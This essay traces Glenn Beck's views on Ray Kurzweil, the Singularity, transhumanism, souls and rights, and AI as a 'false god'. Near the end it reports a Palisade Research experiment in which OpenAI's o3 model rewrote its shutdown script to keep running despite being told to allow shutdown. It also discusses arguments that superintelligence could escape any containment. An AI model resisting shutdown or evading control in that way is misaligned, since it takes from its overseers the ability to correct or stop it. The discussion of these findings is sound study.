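# Glenn Beck on Ray Kurzweil, the singularity, transhumanism and religious objections to AI

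## Kurzweil's forecasts and how Beck took them up

Glenn Beck, an American conservative, hosts a nationally syndicated radio programme and co-founded Blaze Media. Since 2008 he has discussed on air the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expects people to merge with machines by about 2045. Beck has believed much of the forecast and disliked much of it, and he has treated the merger as a question about the soul, human dignity and pride.

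By 2009, about 350 stations carried Beck's radio show, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Glenn Beck's ride to cable stardom* (2009). After years of alcoholism and a failed first marriage, he remarried, looked for a church with his new wife, and in 1999 joined the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, commonly known as the Mormon church.

Kurzweil became known for machines that read print aloud to blind people, and later for music synthesizers. His books, including *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), contain the forecasts that interested Beck.

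### The forecast

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology progresses exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, for example, so better computers help them develop the next generation faster. If one quantity grows by one unit a year and another doubles every year, both starting at 1, they reach 3 and 4 after two years, and an observer could easily mistake them for the same kind of growth. After ten years they reach 11 and 1,024, and after thirty years they reach 31 and more than a billion. According to a viewer's notes posted online as *Ray Kurzweil predictions*, Kurzweil drew the same contrast on Beck's programme in 2008, saying that technology keeps doubling while people think in linear terms.

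Kurzweil starts from computing power at a given price, which "gets twice as fast every year for the same money", he told the radio programme Science Friday. He forecasts that by 2029 machines will match human intelligence, a level that researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the 2030s, he expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to repair organs and link brains to computers. He expects the Singularity around 2045, a period in which technology changes so fast that human life is irreversibly transformed and people merge with machines. He told readers of Science Cheerleader that the pace will be such that "you will not be able to follow it unless you merge" with the technology. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept the 2029 and 2045 dates.

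Kurzweil expects the non-biological part of this hybrid to do most of the thinking. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he predicted that human and machine intelligence together would grow a billionfold by 2045. Thirty yearly doublings give about a billion, so the figure is consistent with assuming that intelligence grows in step with computation. The price of computation has been measured over time, but nobody has comparable data for intelligence or for how easily a brain can be connected to a computer, and the two dates depend on both.

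Exponential trends also stop. Kurzweil's answer, which the same viewer wrote down from one of his talks in *Ray Kurzweil predictions*, is that whenever a technology reaches its limits, the pressure to find a successor produces one, as transistors followed vacuum tubes and integrated circuits followed single transistors. This is a reasonable reading of the history of computing, but a few examples are weak evidence for a general law.

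The Singularity is distinct from two related ideas, the intelligence explosion and transhumanism. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI that is better than people at designing AI keeps improving itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. It does not require people to merge with machines, and they could fall behind instead. Transhumanism is the movement that considers it possible and desirable to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Kurzweil is one of its optimists. *Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil*, on Beck's website, quoted a profile from The Verge saying that Kurzweil believes he can solve the problem of mortality and even bring back his dead father.

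### Two interviews

Beck first had Kurzweil on his CNN Headline News programme on 30 May 2008, and told viewers he had been trying to book him for ten years. Kurzweil demonstrated a mobile phone that scanned a page and read it aloud, highlighting the words as it went. His 1976 reading machine had been the size of a washing machine. The two also discussed health, joining technology to the body, terrorism and, at some length, energy.

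Enough time has passed to check Kurzweil's energy forecast. According to the notes in *Ray Kurzweil predictions*, he told Beck that solar and wind supplied about 1 percent of what was needed and that the figure was doubling every two years. Seven doublings turn 1 percent into 128 percent, so at that rate the world would be running on renewable energy in fourteen years, by 2022. In 2022, fossil fuels still met about four fifths of the world's energy demand. Solar output did grow roughly a hundredfold between 2008 and 2022, which is close to seven doublings, but it began from well under a tenth of 1 percent of the world's electricity. Kurzweil had applied solar's growth rate to a starting share that was nearly all wind, which grew more slowly.

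The second interview aired on TheBlaze's television channel on 20 November 2012, when Kurzweil was promoting a new book, *How to Create a Mind*. TheBlaze's write-up, *Ridiculously Accurate 'Futurist' Shares His Bold Prediction on The Glenn Beck Program* (2012), listed the 2029 and 2045 forecasts, taken from a report of a recent conference talk. It also paraphrased Beck as saying that he and Kurzweil met every five years or so, and that each time more of the predictions seemed to be coming true. The remark suggests why Beck took the rest of the forecast seriously. But his impression is a weak test of the predictions, since a host who sees a guest twice in a decade is likely to remember the ones that came true.

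Beck was still uneasy. The blogger Nikola Danaylov, who does not admire Beck, transcribed parts of Beck's half-hour conversation with Kurzweil in *Glenn Beck Interviews Ray Kurzweil* (2012). Beck said that he searched with Yahoo, although Google worked better, because "I am helping you create artificial intelligence if I use Google". (Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering the following month, as Slashdot's *Interviews* noted.) Beck asked what separated Kurzweil from someone in the eugenics programmes of the 1930s. He also told Kurzweil that he was celebrating and despising him at the same time, because "I just don't know how it's gonna end".

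### "Adapt or Die"

A book published under Beck's name five months before that interview was much more optimistic. In *Cowards*, Beck (2012) promised readers the truth about subjects that politicians and the media were afraid to touch. Its last chapter, "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion", is the longest treatment of the Singularity from Beck's early years of discussing it. A reader posted the text on LessWrong, a forum where the risks of advanced AI are often discussed, under the title *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*.

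The chapter opens with a time traveller showing an iPhone to English scientists in 1678. They take it for magic, and they would have found the eradication of smallpox or the moon landings just as absurd. Beck and his writers use the story to argue that the past is a poor guide to technology, and they present Kurzweil as the man who would have foreseen these advances. They then explain the law of accelerating returns by comparing the growth of knowledge to compound interest, and repeat Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring twenty thousand years of progress at today's rate.

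They do not derive that figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, the first decade counts for 20 years at the old rate, the second for 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, which adds up to 20,460. The figure depends on the doubling continuing without a break for a century. In support, Beck and his writers cite research from the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which found that technologies tend to improve exponentially or faster. That research covers trends so far and does not show how long any of them will continue.

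Beck and his writers call Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity rather vague and turn to the intelligence explosion as the older and more precise idea, a distinction many popular accounts miss. In an intelligence explosion, an AI that could improve its own design without waiting for people would become better at improving itself, and could end up smarter than all of humanity put together. To show that Kurzweil is not alone, they cite other experts. Justin Rattner, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected some kind of Singularity by 2048; the philosopher David Chalmers gave an intelligence explosion even odds by 2100; and participants at a 2009 conference on AI tended to give it even odds by 2045. These opinions show that serious people held the view, but they come from people who had already chosen to think about the subject, some of them by attending a conference on it.

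The rest of the chapter is mostly hopeful. Self-improving machines could cure cancer, find clean energy, and perhaps "eradicate suffering and death just as we once eradicated smallpox". People might explore the galaxy while backup copies of their minds stay at home. Nothing in the chapter suggests that copying a mind might raise a problem about the soul, which is striking because Beck would soon question Kurzweil directly about eugenics.

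The warning appears in a sidebar headed "Intelligent Design?". It says that once machines are much more capable than people, people will be no better placed to negotiate with them than chimpanzees are with us, and that every kind of AI anyone then knew how to build "definitely would not want the same things we do". To address this, it says, researchers would need a better decision theory, meaning a mathematical account of how an agent should choose, and new methods for working out what people actually prefer. The sidebar names two groups working on this, the Singularity Institute in the United States and the Future of Humanity Institute in Britain, and criticizes humanity for spending more on lipstick research.

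The references come largely from the same circle. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value". Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, and Muehlhauser was its executive director, according to the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*. The notes would have led a reader to the technical literature on AI risk as it stood in 2012.

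The last third of the chapter turns to themes typical of Beck. He writes, "The machines won't be the problem; humans will be." He argues that entrenched powers in business and government see technology cutting out the middleman, and that they try to hold on by making the public dependent on the state. They will fail, he says, because the explosion will come as long as science continues, but they could leave the country unprepared. He cites Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who estimates that the world economy might double every week to a month after the Singularity, compared with about every fifteen years now. He also warns that a machine might find a cure for cancer and the Food and Drug Administration might refuse to allow it.

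That sentence conflicts with the sidebar. If every known design for an AI would have the wrong goals, then the machines are a problem, and an official who slowed them down might be helping everyone. The chapter obscures this conflict by using "prepare" in two senses. In the sidebar, preparing means solving a research problem before anyone builds the machine. In the main text, it means becoming adaptable, ready to see one's work change "four to five or fifty times" in a lifetime, and refusing to let politicians blame progress for the country's troubles. Adaptability would not make workers any safer from an AI with the wrong goals.

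### Who wrote it, and whether it helped

Readers on LessWrong were astonished, and several doubted that Beck had written any of it. One remarked that Beck openly says his books are ghostwritten. Another guessed that a hired writer had done the research and that Beck, who was well disposed to the subject after interviewing Kurzweil, had approved the result. A third thought it very unlikely that an assistant could have slipped such views past him. These guesses are compatible, since Beck could have approved and agreed with a text that someone else wrote.

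Beck may not have written the *Cowards* chapter himself. The New American's *Book Review* reports that he made the book with the help of 14 writers and seven contributors and researchers, and a Goodreads reviewer counted 16 contributors credited on the title page. Neither review identifies who wrote the chapter. Two years earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Glenn Beck's 'The Overton Window'* (2010) had described the prose of Beck's novel as the work of his writing team. The chapter does explain in the first person why "I wanted to write about this topic", but a ghostwriter could have written that. It is safest to treat the chapter as a position that Beck published under his name, and to look for his own convictions in what he has said aloud.

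The livelier argument on LessWrong was about whether Beck's attention did any good. One reader called the chapter the best mainstream write-up of the Singularity Institute's ideas so far. Objectors worried about being associated with Beck, who had a very poor reputation among the donors, academics and policy-makers whose help the field needed. They feared that if a television host or newspaper columnist mocked the chapter, those people would remember the mockery. One reader feared that people would gradually start to choose sides on AI risk according to their politics.

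Less worried readers pointed out that most buyers of the book liked Beck and would come away better informed. They thought Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor at the time, was unlikely to mind. Beck was also on the air for hours a day, which gave his critics more provocative material than a sober chapter full of footnotes. Finally, the chapter named Kurzweil so often that nobody could mistake the idea for Beck's own, an argument that persuaded at least one worried reader to lower his estimate of the danger. That was probably the right response to a single chapter. The fear about politics is harder to dismiss because it concerned what would happen if Beck kept returning to the subject, which he did.

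Some readers found the chapter less surprising because Beck is a Latter-day Saint, and they thought Latter-day Saints were friendlier to transhumanism than other Christians. A former member who had attended the church's Brigham Young University replied that a typical Mormon in Utah would find such ideas bizarre. Another commenter asserted that Beck had used the 2008 interview to claim the Singularity for intelligent design, the view that nature shows the work of a designer. The chapter contains no such argument beyond the pun in its sidebar's heading.

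### How good were the predictions?

Both the chapter and the show presented Kurzweil's record as the reason to listen to him. Beck and his writers state that of 147 predictions he had made for 2009, 78 percent proved entirely correct and another 8 percent roughly correct. They do not mention that Kurzweil graded the predictions himself. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed the forecasts from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Six years after *Cowards*, TheBlaze's *Beck weighs in on Google futurist's stunning prediction* (2018) said he "boasts an 86 percent accuracy rate", which is the sum of the two percentages.

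The chapter's own example shows how generously the predictions could be graded. According to the chapter, every portable computer had a keyboard in 1999, and Kurzweil was right to predict that most would not by 2009, because by then most were music players, smartphones, tablets and game machines. But if a game machine counts as a portable computer, the first claim is false, since millions of people were carrying Game Boys in 1999. If only laptops count, the prediction failed. The prediction is correct only if the meaning of "portable computer" changes partway through the argument.

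Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check and published it on LessWrong in January 2013. He first marked ten of the 2009 predictions, drawn at random, and judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent. He could not classify the other one. He then recruited volunteers to mark the whole set, and they too judged about half of it correct. That is a respectable score for specific claims about technology made ten years ahead, though it is far below 86 percent.

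Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the same book's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil had made both sets at the same time and by the same method, but the twenty-year predictions did much worse than the ten-year ones. When Beck met him in 2012, the merger with machines that Kurzweil predicted was thirty-three years away, further ahead than either set had looked.

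## The argument about the soul, human nature and rights

Over several broadcasts between November 2012 and February 2014, Beck turned his unease about Kurzweil's forecasts into a moral argument, which he made mostly by asking questions. He began in November 2012 with the bluntest question, asking Kurzweil how he differed from a eugenicist of the 1930s.

### The eugenics question

Beck had previously attacked eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, on air. Media Matters' *Beck* (2010), a post by a liberal group that monitors conservative broadcasters, quoted him calling the early progressives who supported eugenics "evil" and saying he saw traces of it "alive today". He also used eugenics as an example of scientists lending their authority to a government. In a tirade against Al Gore, quoted in CBS News' *Science*, he listed the scientists behind eugenics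 next to those behind global warming and compared the silencing of dissenters to Hitler's methods. Given this history, Beck's question to Kurzweil reflected worries about both redesigning human beings and who would be in charge of it.

Beck's refusal to use Google, so as not to help create AI, belongs with the second worry. He told Kurzweil that he was no technophobe and liked technology, but "I just don't trust…" The remark breaks off there in Danaylov's transcribed extracts. Beck had mixed feelings about Kurzweil because he did not know how it would all end. That amounts to accusing Kurzweil of a reckless gamble, a lesser charge than the comparison with eugenics suggests.

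Danaylov left out Kurzweil's answers, but transhumanists usually reply to the comparison with eugenics by saying that they want people to choose for themselves. American eugenicists worked through the law. States sterilized more than 60,000 people, many of them inmates of public institutions, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. The Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's statement of principles, favours wide personal choice over the technologies people use on their own bodies and minds. If eugenics was wrong because the state imposed its own idea of a good human being, that objection doesn't apply to an adult who pays for a better memory.

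This answers the charge of coercion well, and Beck saw an example in 2008, when Kurzweil demonstrated his pocket reading machine on the show. A device that reads print to a blind person harms nobody. But parents who choose genes for a child choose for someone who cannot consent, and adults can feel pressure to use a technology even when no law requires it. Kurzweil expects people who do not merge with machines to be unable to follow what is going on.

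David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist and an ally of Beck's on this subject, joked about that pressure in "The Closing of the Scientific Mind", an essay for Commentary. In a passage that appeared in TheBlaze's *Yale Prof Gelertner calls scientific establishment 'an international bully'* (2014), he wrote of young people who look forward to brain chips that will put them ahead of everybody except the friends who have "the same chips implanted". If a chip's benefit is being ahead of other people, that benefit disappears once everyone has one, but anyone without a chip is then at a disadvantage. Someone who gives in to that pressure has still chosen, unlike a woman whom the state sterilized. But "voluntary" covers both the blind reader and the worker who gets a chip to keep a job, and the worker's case is harder to judge.

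### "Endowed by our creator"

Beck asked his main question on 6 February 2013, in a programme about technology and ethics. He compared technology to fire, which is useful as long as people control it. He cited drones as an example of a debate that came too late, because the president was already using them and, in Beck's view, almost nobody was discussing the ethics. He then turned to changes in people themselves. Engineers had built a "million dollar bionic man" named Rex with artificial organs, and researchers had printed human embryonic stem cells in the hope of one day printing whole organs. Beck said doctors already send soldiers home with repaired bodies but untreated inner wounds. A veteran who reportedly had post-traumatic stress disorder had just shot and killed the former sniper Chris Kyle.

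According to TheBlaze's *'Transhumanist Movement' Is Coming* (2013), Beck then asked where people would draw the line between life and non-life. He also asked what it would mean to say that our creator endowed us with rights if we "lose the concept of the soul" and also "become the creator". This alludes to the Declaration of Independence, which states that all men "are endowed by their Creator with certain unalienable Rights". Beck left it as a question, so the steps below reconstruct the argument it implies in words that are not his.

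1. People have unalienable rights because a Creator gave them those rights.
2. The soul marks which beings the Creator gave them to.
3. If people make minds of their own and stop believing in the soul, they lose both the giver of rights and the means of telling who holds them.
4. Rights then depend on whoever has power, who can also take them away.

The third step could mean either that people lose their rights or that society stops respecting them. If God gives people their rights, they keep those rights even when people stop believing in Him. Someone who denies that his neighbour has a soul is mistaken, and the neighbour still has his rights. Beck spoke of losing the *concept* of the soul, so his argument makes better sense as a prediction about what a society will respect once it stops believing.

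History partly supports the prediction. The Soviet Union was officially atheist, and its citizens had no rights that the party could not override. But Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration, enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. Abolitionists later used its words against slavery, so an appeal to the Creator can be powerful, but many believers readily decided that it did not cover everyone. Denmark and Sweden, where few people now go to church, protect free speech and fair trials better than most countries.

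The part of the argument about becoming the creator has religious replies. Parents already make new minds, and nobody thinks this makes them the source of their children's rights. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, used that comparison in 1950 to answer the objection that machines cannot think because God gives souls only to people. He wrote that people who build a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do, since both only provide a home for a soul that God creates.

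Some Latter-day Saints go further. *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2015) calls the idea that humanity "should learn how to be compassionate creators" essential to Mormonism. The claim has some basis in doctrine, because the church teaches that people can become like God. But few members have taken it up. A critique with the same main title, from a foundation that publishes Latter-day Saint scholarship, put the Mormon Transhumanist Association at 591 members in a church of many millions.

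In PBS's *Ray Kurzweil Extended Interview*, Kurzweil called evolution, technological as well as biological, "a spiritual process" in which beings grow more godlike without ever reaching the ideal. Beck might well object to that view more than to plain disbelief.

### Rights without a Creator

Many people defend human rights without claiming that they come from God. When the United Nations drew up the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, some delegates wanted it to mention God. The drafters left God out so that believers and unbelievers could both accept the text, and wrote instead that human beings are "endowed with reason and conscience". They showed that people can agree on rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Beck could fairly reply that powerful people can revoke an agreement.

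Secular philosophers try to answer that reply by basing rights on a fact about people that no government can change. Followers of Immanuel Kant base them on reason, and argue that nobody may treat a being that can set its own goals as a mere tool. Others base them on the capacity to suffer, and Kurzweil's view is close to theirs. In *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), the transcript of an event at MIT, he said that "our whole moral and ethical and legal system is based on consciousness", and particularly on the idea that it is wrong to make another conscious being suffer. If he is right, torturing a prisoner wrongs that prisoner regardless of what anyone believes about souls.

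These accounts have more difficulty than Beck's in explaining why all people have equal standing. Reason comes in degrees, and a newborn baby or a person with advanced dementia has less of it than most adults. A believer can say that each of them has a complete soul. Eugenicists ranked people by ability, and their programme is ruled out at once if everyone has the same standing whatever their ability. Secular philosophers have answers, for instance that anyone who can feel at all qualifies for equal standing, but they have to argue for an equality that Beck can take as given. This is the best point in favour of his argument, though it gives people a reason to wish that the first two steps were true without giving them a reason to think so.

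### Gelernter's line between body and mind

As Beck's guest on 6 February, Gelernter proposed a limit on merging people with machines that does not depend on the soul. He said that machines that merge only with the body improve human life by making people stronger and letting them live longer. He feared that people would lose what makes them human if machines merged with the mind, because this would change thought. He illustrated the constancy of human nature by pointing out that painters have not improved over the centuries, although paint has.

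Paralysed patients are a hard case for this distinction. In 2012, researchers reported that a woman who had been unable to move her limbs or speak for almost fifteen years had drunk coffee by steering a robotic arm with her thoughts. Electrodes in the part of her brain that controls movement picked up signals when she imagined moving her own arm, and a computer turned them into commands. The machine joined with her brain to give her back some use of a body. Beck had described something similar three weeks before the programme, in TheBlaze's *How Are Advancing Tech, the 'Singularity' and Gov't Regulation All Connected?* (2013). He imagined that in thirty-five years people could repair or replace a limb by picturing it, and that their brains would download information from the internet. Under Gelernter's distinction, the limb is permitted and the downloads are forbidden, though the same connection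 to the brain might serve for both.

Gelernter could allow implants that only read a patient's intentions and forbid those that change how she thinks. This rule would permit the robotic arm, but it works less well for deep brain stimulation. That treatment sends current into the brain through electrodes to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and it sometimes affects the patient's mood or self-control. A memory implant for someone with Alzheimer's disease would change her thinking on purpose, and her family would probably say it had given her back to them. A distinction between treatment and enhancement fits these cases better, although a device that restored a failing memory might also improve a good one.

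Gelernter's other statements make it harder to maintain his line between changing the body and changing the mind. In the MIT debate he said that "you don't just think with your brain, you think with your body", because the body amplifies emotion. In the Commentary essay, as PJ Media's *'The Closing of the Scientific Mind'* quotes it, he asked, "Where does the physical end and the mental begin?" and described how bodily sensations and mental states keep changing one another. If so, nobody can be sure that changing the body won't change the mind. By then he also had doubts about changing the body. In the part of the essay that ran in Hot Air's *The closing of the scientific mind* (2014), he wrote that we have no idea what a man with steel skin, a nuclear reactor for a stomach and an IQ of 10,000 would be.

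That passage contains a better argument than the one he gave on television. Gelernter grants that each change to a person "might be defended as an improvement", but objects to their combined effect. He argues that people know who they are through kinship with their parents and ancestors and by recognizing themselves in human history, and that a person who became different enough would find "no reflection anywhere he looks". The argument does not depend on an exact point at which a person has changed too much, just as men go bald although nobody can say which hair made the difference. Someone might still understand the loss and accept it in return for another fifty years of life. Gelernter doubted that the choice would stay private, because enhanced people would leave everyone else behind and might reduce them to "slaves or dogs".

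He also told Beck why he thought scientists were heading this way. Most of them, he said, had once seen their work through the lens of faith, which limited them, and that limit was gone. National Review quotes a similar claim from the essay, that science used to build on "a deep belief in human dignity".

The history of eugenics counts against that claim. In the early twentieth century, when religion had a much larger place in public life, eugenics "fell squarely in the mainstream of scientific and popular culture", according to the Yale historian Daniel Kevles, quoted by Econlib. Theodore Roosevelt warned of "race suicide", and the young Winston Churchill favoured sterilization and labour camps for "mental defectives". The American Eugenics Society ran a contest for the best sermon on eugenics. The Catholic Church did condemn compulsory sterilization in 1930, so particular doctrines could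 restrain people, but faith in general did not.

### "We'll have to decide"

At the end of 2013, Beck discussed a telephone call that showed how hard it can be to tell people from machines. Michael Scherer, Time magazine's Washington bureau chief, had answered a call from a woman's voice offering health insurance. The voice laughed off his questions and insisted that it was a live person, but Scherer concluded that it was a robot. Beck found the story "both hysterical and terrifying", according to TheBlaze's *'Hysterical and Terrifying'* (2013), and was most disturbed that someone seemed to have programmed a machine to lie. He predicted that the technology would be perfect within two years. The company behind the calls later told Time that live operators had been playing recorded phrases. On that account, Scherer had mistaken a person for a machine, the reverse of the error Beck feared. That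 mistake is at least as serious if rights depend on the distinction.

On 24 February 2014, Beck raised the subject with Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, and Jared Cohen, its director of ideas, who had come to discuss their book *The New Digital Age*. Schmidt said that consciousness is what makes humans unique. Beck asked whether a robot would be alive if someone made it conscious. "Maybe, maybe not. We'll have to decide," Schmidt replied, according to TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck Has a Fascinating Talk With the Google Guys* (2014).

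To anyone who shares Beck's premises, this sounds like the last step of his argument coming true, with the chairman of a very powerful company using "we" where the Declaration has "Creator". Schmidt later added that society, not only Google or other technology companies, would make such decisions. He had good reason to hesitate, since neither philosophers nor scientists can explain consciousness. Beck's question also conflated life with moral standing. Bacteria are alive but have no rights, and a conscious robot could suffer even if it were not alive in the biological sense.

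Schmidt thought that anything like this was many years away. "2030, according to the guy who works for you," Beck answered, meaning Kurzweil. That roughly matches Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, which is 2029. His date for the Singularity is 2045, and neither date is a prediction of when machines will be conscious. At MIT, Kurzweil had said that nobody could build a consciousness detector without putting philosophical assumptions into it. Passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges take it for human, would not prove that the machine felt anything. He predicted that people would come to believe machines were conscious anyway, partly because clever machines will "get mad at us if we don't believe them".

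That prediction supports Beck's worry better than anything Schmidt said. No government determines whether a being is conscious, but if nobody can detect consciousness, somebody still has to decide which beings to count as conscious. Believers face the same problem, since no instrument detects a soul either.

At MIT, Gelernter credited minds to creatures that resemble us, as we do with a sleeping stranger, and he doubted that software could ever qualify. He could imagine carrying out any program by hand, one instruction at a time, without creating a new consciousness. Kurzweil replied that, by the same reasoning, brains would not be conscious, because each neuron is only a small machine that shuffles chemicals. Gelernter allowed that he might be wrong. He compared the question to the long search for a substitute for ultramarine, a pigment that painters could get only from a rare stone. Chemists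 eventually made one, but nobody had grounds to assume beforehand that they would. He also said that he was claiming nothing magical or transcendental about the mind, so this part of his case does not support Beck's argument about the soul.

Beck pressed Schmidt on Kurzweil's idea of downloading a person's consciousness into a computer. Schmidt complained, fairly, that Beck was presenting speculation as fact. Beck answered that people should settle what life is before the machines arrive, an argument that does not depend on Kurzweil's dates being right. He also asked what would happen if worse people took over Google, and Schmidt assured him that the staff would riot before letting the company change its purpose. According to *Glenn to Google* (2014), on Beck's own website, the company's talk of making the world a better place frustrated Beck, who compared it to the generic answers a president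 gives in an interview.

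## The argument that AI is a false god

In 2014 Beck asked Schmidt what would happen if worse people took over Google, and by 2025 he was warning that AI itself might take over. His argument that AI is a false god makes two claims. The first is that people will treat AI as a god, which is idolatry. The second is that they overestimate their power to control it, which is hubris. An engineer who regards AI as an ordinary tool but wrongly assumes that the off switch will always work is guilty of hubris but not idolatry.

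### A "god" without a soul

On 29 March 2025 Beck dropped his podcast's usual format for a 55-minute warning that a new "god" without a soul "may overtake us all", according to the description of The Glenn Beck Podcast episode *Glenn Beck WARNS* (2025). He began with God's existence, asking "How could He not?" and considering whether physics and mathematics point to a designer. In the description, the Golem, Frankenstein, Pandora's box and Icarus are "all the same story".

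The four stories differ. In the best-known Jewish legend of the Golem, a rabbi in Prague makes a man out of clay to protect his community, but the Golem has no judgment and runs wild. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student builds a creature and abandons it in disgust, and it kills his brother, friend and bride in revenge. The Greek Pandora opens a jar and lets out evils that nobody can put back. Icarus flies on wings of feathers and wax, ignores his father's warning about the sun, and falls into the sea.

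The Golem comes closest to Beck's claim, since it is powerful, has no soul and was built for a good purpose. But in many versions the rabbi stops it by rubbing a letter off its forehead, whereas Beck thinks people will be unable to shut AI down. Shelley's creature has feelings and reads Milton, and her warning is largely about a maker who neglects his creation. Pandora fits the fear of a mistake that nobody can undo. In July 2025, Beck called Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, "Pandora's box" (Blaze Media, 2025). Icarus fits the charge of hubris best, though his father flew on the same kind of wings and landed safely.

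The biblical attack on idols is a closer comparison than these stories, in which nobody worships the thing he has made or let loose. In Isaiah 44, a man cuts down a tree, cooks his dinner over half of it, carves the other half into a god and begs it to save him. The passage mocks him because the idol is a piece of wood and can do nothing. Beck fears a machine that could do a great deal, so he needs another reason to call it a false god. Believers have one, because they hold that nothing people make can be the Creator, however powerful it is. For everyone else, a false god can only mean something that people trust more than it deserves.

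Beck gave his clearest account of why a machine would have no soul on 2 February 2026, in The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program*. He recalled telling Kurzweil that a person downloaded into a computer would not live forever. He argued that a copy that could never change would be a record, and that a copy that could change would need something to guide the changes. He said that God had guided him only in the second half of his own life, which took him "to a completely different place", and that a machine would not reflect on God in that way.

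This shows that a copy might develop differently from the original, but not that it would lack life, since Beck was alive before he turned to God. He also said in the same broadcast that software does not have to be conscious to be dangerous. "Fire isn't conscious", he said, and it destroys lives.

### Do the builders think they are making a god?

Beck has said more than once that scientists think they are creating a god. In an undated radio segment, The Glenn Beck Program's *Are Scientists Harvesting Human Embryos to Power Supercomputers?!*, he said this of scientists who do not necessarily believe in God, and added that they were now "harvesting God's creation to power their new God". He was talking about FinalSpark, a company that connects small clusters of living human brain cells to electronics. This is a poor example because FinalSpark makes the clusters from adult cells that scientists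 have turned back into stem cells, not embryos, and uses them to process information, not to supply electricity.

In October 2025 Beck told the MIT physicist Max Tegmark that "Sam Altman believes he's creating God", according to the transcript on Beck's website, *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!* Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Tegmark answered by quoting Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge", according to Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025). Altman argued in the essay that people would "design our own descendants" and should look for a successful way to merge with machines. That is Kurzweil's programme, and it doesn't require anyone to worship anything. Altman also told the Financial Times in 2023 that OpenAI's real product was "magic intelligence in the sky", which sounds religious but could equally be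 a sales pitch.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, is a better example for Beck. He founded Way of the Future, a church devoted to worshipping AI. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's *Is it possible for an AI to 'hasten the coming'* (2025) covers the church's history, among other subjects. Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that what people were going to create "will effectively be a god". Some people in Silicon Valley do talk as Beck says they do, but one small church is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, where money, curiosity and fear of competitors explain most of what companies do.

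### "A baby gate"

Beck combined the two charges in an interview with Allie Beth Stuckey, another host on his network. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026) reported the interview on 30 May 2026. Beck said Altman wants a god "because he thinks, strangely ... he can control it". He insisted that nobody would ever control artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and said that "everything we would do is a baby gate".

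The article opens with speculation that the Antichrist of the Book of Revelation will be an AI or a cyborg, or will use AI as a weapon. The staff writer wrote that passage, and Beck does not mention the Antichrist in any of his quoted remarks. He compared AI to an "alien life form" that could be "hostile".

A baby gate works because the toddler doesn't understand the latch. People trying to contain ASI would be like toddlers building a gate to hold an adult. They could block only the escape routes they had thought of, and a much more intelligent system would probably find others. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on belief in God.

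"Never" is still too strong. Greater intelligence does not guarantee escape from every constraint, and constraints matter only if a machine's goals conflict with them. The sidebar in *Cowards* warned that machines would not share human goals and pointed to research as the hope for changing that. If the research succeeded, control would matter much less. That possibility is a reason to doubt Beck's certainty, but it is a poor reason to relax because nobody yet knows how to give machines human goals reliably.

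Beck has repeatedly cited one experiment by Palisade Research, which studies AI safety. He read out a news report about it in *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, a 2025 broadcast of The Glenn Beck Program. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a shutdown would follow the third. In 7 of 100 runs in which they had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the model rewrote the shutdown script so that it could continue. By February 2026, Beck was saying that the model had been told to prepare for a shutdown at midnight and had hidden.

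Beck took the result as a sign of rebellion. "This time, we are the creator," he said in 2025, and he suggested that AI might deny and kill its makers just as people deny God. Palisade's researchers instead suggested that training on maths and programming may reward a model more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. A model that disables its off switch because it learned to finish tasks is as hard to stop as one that resents its creator, and engineers looking for resentment would not anticipate it. In July 2026, Beck returned to the subject with reports of AI systems escaping containment, according to the episode description for The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026).

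Altman himself doesn't sound sure that he can control a god, so the charge of overconfidence fits him less well. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next". Two months later, *'I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched'* (Roytburg, 2025) compared him to a Frankenstein figure haunted by the scale of his creation. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. But he has kept building AI, and Beck could fairly argue that doing so without knowing what happens next is worse than doing so in the mistaken belief that it is safe.

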